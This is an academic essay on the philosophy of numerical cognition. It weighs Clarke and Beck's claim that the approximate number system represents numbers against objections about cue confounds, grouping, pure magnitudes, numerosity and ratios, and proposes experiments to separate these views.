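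Clarke and Beck reply that the same argument would also rule out perception of duration and area. Judgments of duration vary with the size and brightness of the stimulus, and judgments of area vary with the number of items, but nobody concludes that people cannot perceive duration or area. The irrelevant feature might affect the signal before the brain estimates number, or compete with number when the person chooses an answer. Using that feature might even be sensible, since a correlated cue can improve an imprecise estimate.

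The sceptics' other argument is that every control leaves something uncontrolled, so people might switch cues between trials. Clarke and Beck accept that this is possible but consider it ad hoc, because the sceptics have not proposed a rule for combining or switching cues that works across many experiments. They also cite comparisons between sight and hearing. Newborns who have heard a certain number of tones look longer at arrays with the same number of items, and preschool children compare dots with tones about as well as they compare dots with dots. Gebuis and colleagues objected that if the brain has one abstract code for number, people should do as well comparing across senses as within one. Clarke and Beck answer that correlated features probably help people compare two visual displays, so people may do worse without them.

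This defence works better for a person than for a single unit. A sceptic about a visual unit only has to explain its responses to dots, and one fixed rule, aggregate Fourier power corrected for contrast, might do so. Clarke and Beck could reply that this rule only describes how the brain computes number. They compare number with depth, which the visual system estimates from several separate cues. We say the system represents depth because depth is what these cues have in common and explains why the system uses them. The same reasoning supports the claim that the cross-format unit represents number, but it gives little support to that claim about a unit that tracks only Fourier power, because that unit has no separate cues for number to unify.

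### Number depends on grouping

Clarke and Beck's main positive argument is that number is a second-order property, meaning that a set has a number only relative to a way of dividing it into items. You can weigh the shoes in a closet without dividing them into items, but to say how many there are, you have to decide whether to count shoes or pairs. Philosophers call the rule for what counts as one item a sortal.

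Ball's *On Representational Content and Format in Core Numerical Cognition* traces this idea to George Berkeley, who observed that one book has many pages and each page has many lines, and concluded that number exists only in the mind. Gottlob Frege accepted the observation but not the conclusion. Once we have chosen to count pages, the number of pages is an objective fact.

Weight, length and smell do not depend on a sortal. In one experiment, elephants sniffed two covered buckets of sunflower seeds and generally chose the one with more seeds, and their accuracy followed Weber's law. The experimenters took this as evidence of a number sense, but Clarke and Beck point out that the elephants may just have followed the stronger smell.

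Dots look less numerous when bars join them. A small break in each bar greatly weakens this illusion, although it barely changes the area or the spatial frequencies in the image. People's number system therefore seems to depend on how dots are grouped into items.

Stefan Buijsman objected that the displays had few items, so people might have used a separate system that tracks up to about four objects. In their reply to the commentaries, *Numbers, numerosities, and new directions*, Clarke and Beck explain that he had relied on an illustration with four circles. The displays in the experiment had 12, 24 or 48, and later experimenters found the same effect with 16 and 32 dots, which seems to answer the objection.

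Another commentary, Marshall's *The number sense represents multitudes and magnitudes* (2021), argues that we can explain as much by saying that the system represents multitudes of objects. But a unit tuned to four responds to one set of four dots and also to a set of four other dots, and these are different multitudes. They have their number of members in common, so it is hard to explain the unit's response to both without mentioning number.

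Aulet and Lourenco raise a more difficult objection, that if perceived number were second-order, people should find it just as easy to keep seeing separate dots as to see joined pairs. Clarke and Beck reply that a system can apply a sortal even if the person cannot choose it. By default, vision picks out connected, bounded objects, but the number system also enumerates tones, hand taps and the jumps of a toy rabbit.

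This reply shows that the sortal can vary between kinds of stimulus. The shoes illustrate the stronger point that the same things can have two different numbers. To test a unit for this, an experimenter could show a monkey six dots in three close pairs, and train it to judge the number of dots after one cue and the number of pairs after another. The image is identical and every dot matters in both cases. A unit that prefers three and fires only after the "pairs" cue would be following number under a particular grouping. An area unit should respond equally after both cues. So should a Fourier unit, unless attending to pairs strengthens the coarser patterns in its input. Varying the distance between the dots in each pair would help detect this effect.

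Asking the monkey to judge only the red dots in a mixed display would be a weaker test, because attention could strengthen the signals from those dots. A unit that tracked the total area of the attended dots would then also change its response.

### Pure magnitude

The philosopher Tyler Burge proposed in 2010 that the system represents pure magnitudes, an idea from the ancient Greek mathematician Eudoxus. The ratio of a square's diagonal to its side cannot be expressed in whole numbers, so Eudoxus needed a theory of ratios that covered lengths as well as numbers. His magnitudes, whether discrete or continuous, can be compared in size and can form ratios.

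Gross, Kowalsky and Burge (2021), in *Representation of pure magnitudes in ANS*, defend the proposal as the more economical explanation. As Clarke and Beck report the argument, the approximate number system cannot count, match items one to one, or step from one number to the next, and pure magnitudes have exactly the structure that the system uses. Perception also represents length without units, since you can see how long a piano is without seeing it in metres. Gross and colleagues take this as a sign that perception already uses pure magnitudes.

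Clarke and Beck answer that perceived length has no units because length itself has none. They also argue that pure magnitudes have too much structure, because they include ratios we would now express with irrational numbers, such as √2, and there is no evidence that the system is sensitive to these. That answers the claim of a perfect fit, but it is not a reason to reject pure magnitudes, because Clarke and Beck also argue that a mind can represent something without being sensitive to all of its essential properties. People thought about water, for example, long before they knew its chemical composition. If so, a system could represent pure magnitudes without being sensitive to irrational ratios.

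Clarke and Beck's better argument is about grouping. If the system represented an amount that could equally be a number or a length, its content would not reflect the choice of a sortal, the concept that determines what counts as one item. Gross and colleagues reply that perception represents several kinds of pure magnitude, and that one of them, which measures the membership of a collection, does depend on a sortal. Clarke and Beck respond that a discrete magnitude of this kind is a natural number.

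At this point, the two sides expect much the same behaviour and disagree about what should be called "number". The answer depends partly on what numbers are. Samuels and Snyder (2023), in *Number Concepts*, complain that psychologists usually assume, without defending it, an account on which two is the collection of all sets with two members. Other accounts define numbers by their place in an order or by the structure they form together. Someone who defines numbers by order has more reason to require that a system be able to get from each number to the next to count as representing number.

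One testable version of Burge's proposal is that the brain uses one code for every kind of amount. Units that respond to large numbers of dots should then also respond to long lines and long durations, and later stages should treat these signals as interchangeable. Clarke and Beck cite Darko Odic's finding that children's precision with number develops differently from their precision with other magnitudes. This counts against a single code, although separate early stages could still feed a common later stage.

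### Numerosity and methods of measuring it

Some writers say that the system represents numerosities instead of numbers because it is imprecise. Clarke and Beck call this a double standard, since our perception of distance is also imprecise but nobody says that we perceive "distancosity". A person can represent the exact number of coins in a pocket as "about six", just as they can roughly represent a suitcase's exact weight. According to Clarke and Beck, rough perception and exact counting differ in how they represent number, as a clock with hands and a digital clock show the same time differently.

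Clarke and Beck admit that they have no theory of content to support their conclusion that the number system represents numbers, and say that the leading theories, including Shea's, do not make such fine distinctions. They recommend preferring contents that other sciences already use, and biologists use numbers. Brown, in *Positing numerosities may be metaphysically extravagant; positing representation of numerosities is not*, rejects this rule because many representations don't straightforwardly refer to anything in science. For example, psychologists say that young children have a concept that does not distinguish heat from temperature. Brown concludes that many contents other than number fit the evidence. Clarke and Beck reply that there is overwhelming evidence that children confuse heat with temperature, whereas the number system does not systematically confuse number with other magnitudes.

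dos Santos (2023), in *Non-Numerical Methods of Assessing Numerosity and the Existence of the Number Sense*, defends the word "numerosity" in a different way. He uses it for the size of a set, which mathematicians call its cardinality, and says that number is a scale for measuring this size, as the metre is a scale for measuring length. We can measure length without metres by holding a stick against a window. We can also measure the size of a set without numbers. The organiser of a meeting can ask each person to take one chair and see whether any people or chairs are left over. If everyone has a seat and no chair is empty, the organiser can later point to the chairs to show how many people came.

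dos Santos compares three methods of measuring the size of a set.

| Method | Exact? | What represents the size | Numerical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | yes | a symbol, such as the last number word | yes |
| Tallying | yes | another set of the same size, such as pebbles | no |
| Accumulating | no | a level that rises with each item | no |

An accumulator works like a beaker that receives one cup of water for each item. If the cups vary slightly in size, two and three items produce clearly different levels, but 23 and 24 do not. Most models of the approximate number system are accumulators of some kind.

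Dos Santos says a method is numerical only if it uses exact symbols whose order matches the order of the sizes they stand for. Symbols with no order would work like bus route numbers, which show only whether two buses follow the same route. He grants that tuned units resemble symbols, but calls the term "number neuron" misleading because the units also fire for neighbouring numbers. He concludes that an animal can track numerosity without any numerical ability. This might explain why people's precision in judging the number of dots correlates only weakly with their skill at arithmetic.

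His argument from imprecision is not convincing, because a brain with an exact scale could still give inexact answers. Suppose we engrave the numerals from 1 to 30 on the beaker. Each mark stands for exactly one number of items, but because the cups are uneven, the water will sometimes reach the mark for 24 after only 23 items. The answers would then vary, as people's estimates do, although the symbols are exact. Someone who miscounts a crowd is likewise still using numbers.

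Clarke and Beck object to this approach because they hold that what a system represents does not depend on how the system computes it. They disagree with dos Santos less than it seems, because he is willing to assume that function determines content. He says that the content would then be numerosity, by which he means how many items there are. An accumulator whose function is to track this quantity is in error if it reaches the level for four when five items are present, whether or not we call its method numerical. His distinction makes no difference to whether a unit represents how many dots there are or how much area they cover, but it matters to anyone who wants to infer from a tuned unit that an animal can count or calculate.

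### Whether number requires individuals

How a system processes a set may still limit what it can represent. Ball argues that a system can explicitly represent the cardinal number of a set only if it represents the members as individuals, because cardinal number depends on how things are divided. A picture of something is not enough to represent it as an individual. For example, a cup with an attached handle can look the same as a cup with a loose handle resting against it. But when the handle comes away, you see one object lose a part in the first case and two objects separate in the second.

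Ball argues that the summed activity in the third layer of Dehaene and Changeux's model is not a picture of number, although it resembles one because it increases with the number of objects. Each part of a picture represents part of what the whole picture represents. Two is not part of three in this sense, because a set with exactly three members does not have exactly two. Ball leaves open what each layer of the model represents.

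If he is right, a system that derives number from contrast without separating the items at any stage cannot explicitly represent cardinal number, however accurate it is. That would exclude the corrected Fourier unit unless an earlier stage separated the dots. Clarke and Beck allow that a system could represent number without representing individuals, but their argument from grouping makes that view harder to defend, because a system needs some way to tell one object from two if joining dots is to change its estimate. They accept that the illusion suggests the brain picks out individual items, at least in part.

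### Ratios and rational numbers

Clarke and Beck also propose that the system represents rational numbers, such as ½ and 3.5, as well as whole ones. They cite an experiment in which six-month-old infants saw many displays with four blue pellets for every yellow shape. The infants then looked longer at displays with a ratio of two to one, although the number of each kind of item had varied throughout. The infants did not distinguish three to one from two to one. This resembles the limit for whole numbers at the same age, when infants can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12.

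In another experiment, infants aged 10 to 12 months chose between two hidden lollipops, each drawn from a different jar. One jar held 16 pink and 4 black lollipops, and the other held 24 pink and 96 black. Infants who preferred pink went to the lollipop from the first jar, although that jar contained fewer pink ones. They might have compared areas of colour rather than numbers of lollipops. Area is a less likely explanation for children aged six to eight, who made similar choices when numerals were used to show how many balls of each colour a machine contained.

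Ball, in *Sizes, Ratios, Approximations*, objects that these experiments show sensitivity to ratios, which are not rational numbers. We can add ½ and ¾, but it makes no sense to add the ratios 1:2 and 3:4. Likewise, joining two objects does not add their densities. Clarke and Beck welcome addition as a test and know of no experiment that has tried it, so the claim about rational numbers is still a conjecture.

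One version of the test could use machines that each release one ball at random, with a sweet for every blue ball. A child chooses between a single machine in which three of the five balls are blue and a pair of machines, one with one blue ball out of two and the other with one out of four. The pair gives an average of ½ + ¼ = ¾ of a sweet and the single machine gives ⅗, so a child who adds should choose the pair. A child who pools the contents of the pair gets two blue balls out of six and should choose the single machine, as should a child who considers only the better machine in the pair. The experimenter could rule out a simple preference for two balls by replacing the pair with two machines that each have one blue ball out of four. Their total is only ½, so a child who adds should switch to the single machine.

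### One unit or a whole system

An experimenter can test whether one unit responds to grouping, or responds in the same way to the ratios 4:8 and 16:32. Comparing, adding and ordering require several units and something that acts on their output. A unit that prefers four can't do any of these by itself, nor can it detect one-to-one correspondence or the step from one number to the next. Ball suggests what each of these abilities would show about a system that had it. A system that only compares and adds might represent the sizes of sets without representing them as discrete, since we can also compare and add lengths. Sensitivity to one-to-one correspondence would suggest that the system represents cardinal numbers, and sensitivity to the step from one number to the next would suggest that it represents natural numbers.

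The usual matching task does not require a monkey to know which of two numbers is larger. The monkey can succeed if a later stage checks whether the sample and the test activate the same units. The overlap between the units' tuning curves places four between three and five, but does not determine which end of the scale is larger. Choosing the larger set requires connections that make activity in one unit represent a larger number than activity in another.

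José Luis Bermúdez proposed that the system represents only whether one set has more members than another, just as someone can see that there are more people than chairs without counting either. Clarke and Beck reply with an experiment in which preschool children saw up to 58 dots, saw them covered, and then compared them with a second set. Visual memory holds only three or four objects in detail, so the children must have stored a summary of how many dots there were. A tuned unit that responds to a single display also fits Bermúdez's proposal poorly, unless the brain compares each display with a stored standard. The unit's function may not settle the question, because a bird that brings home one seed for each of its four chicks succeeds whether it represents four seeds or as many seeds as chicks.

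A single unit's firing does not indicate which things are four. On Ball's view, that requires a representation of the individuals, which must come from elsewhere in the system. It is also unclear whether the unit represents "four" or "roughly four". In Ball's example, "eight" is wrong for a collection of nine things but "roughly eight" is right. On a function-based theory, the reward could determine which content the unit has. A unit that makes a monkey choose five is in error if the monkey earns juice only for choosing exactly four, but it may not be if three, four and five all earn the same juice.

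Samuels and Snyder distinguish being two in number from being contestant number two. When items appear one at a time, the fourth item brings the total to four, so a cell that fires at that moment may represent "four" or "fourth". This ambiguity applies to the prefrontal cells that responded to sequences of both dots and sounds. It is less of a problem for the cross-format unit, because four dots shown together have no fourth member. Showing two dots and then two more would distinguish the two possibilities, because the total would reach four at the second display rather than the fourth.

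| Question | Test | Expected results |
|---|---|---|
| Number or a quantity that ignores grouping? | judge the dots or the pairs in the same image | only a response to number changes with the cue |
| "Four" or "fourth"? | two dots, then two more | a unit for "four" fires at the second display, and a unit for "fourth" does not |
| Number or a general amount? | dots, single lines and single tones of varying length | a unit for general amount also responds to length and duration |
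| A stored number or a direct comparison? | hide the first set before showing the second | direct comparison fails for large sets |
| Rational numbers or ratios? | choose between one machine and a pair | only a system that adds follows the sum |

An experimenter could test whether the units represent quantities in order by training an artificial network to choose the larger of two sets, then replacing the units' activity for a set of four with the activity that six items normally produce. If the network uses the units' activity as an ordered scale, it should now choose the set of four over a set of five.
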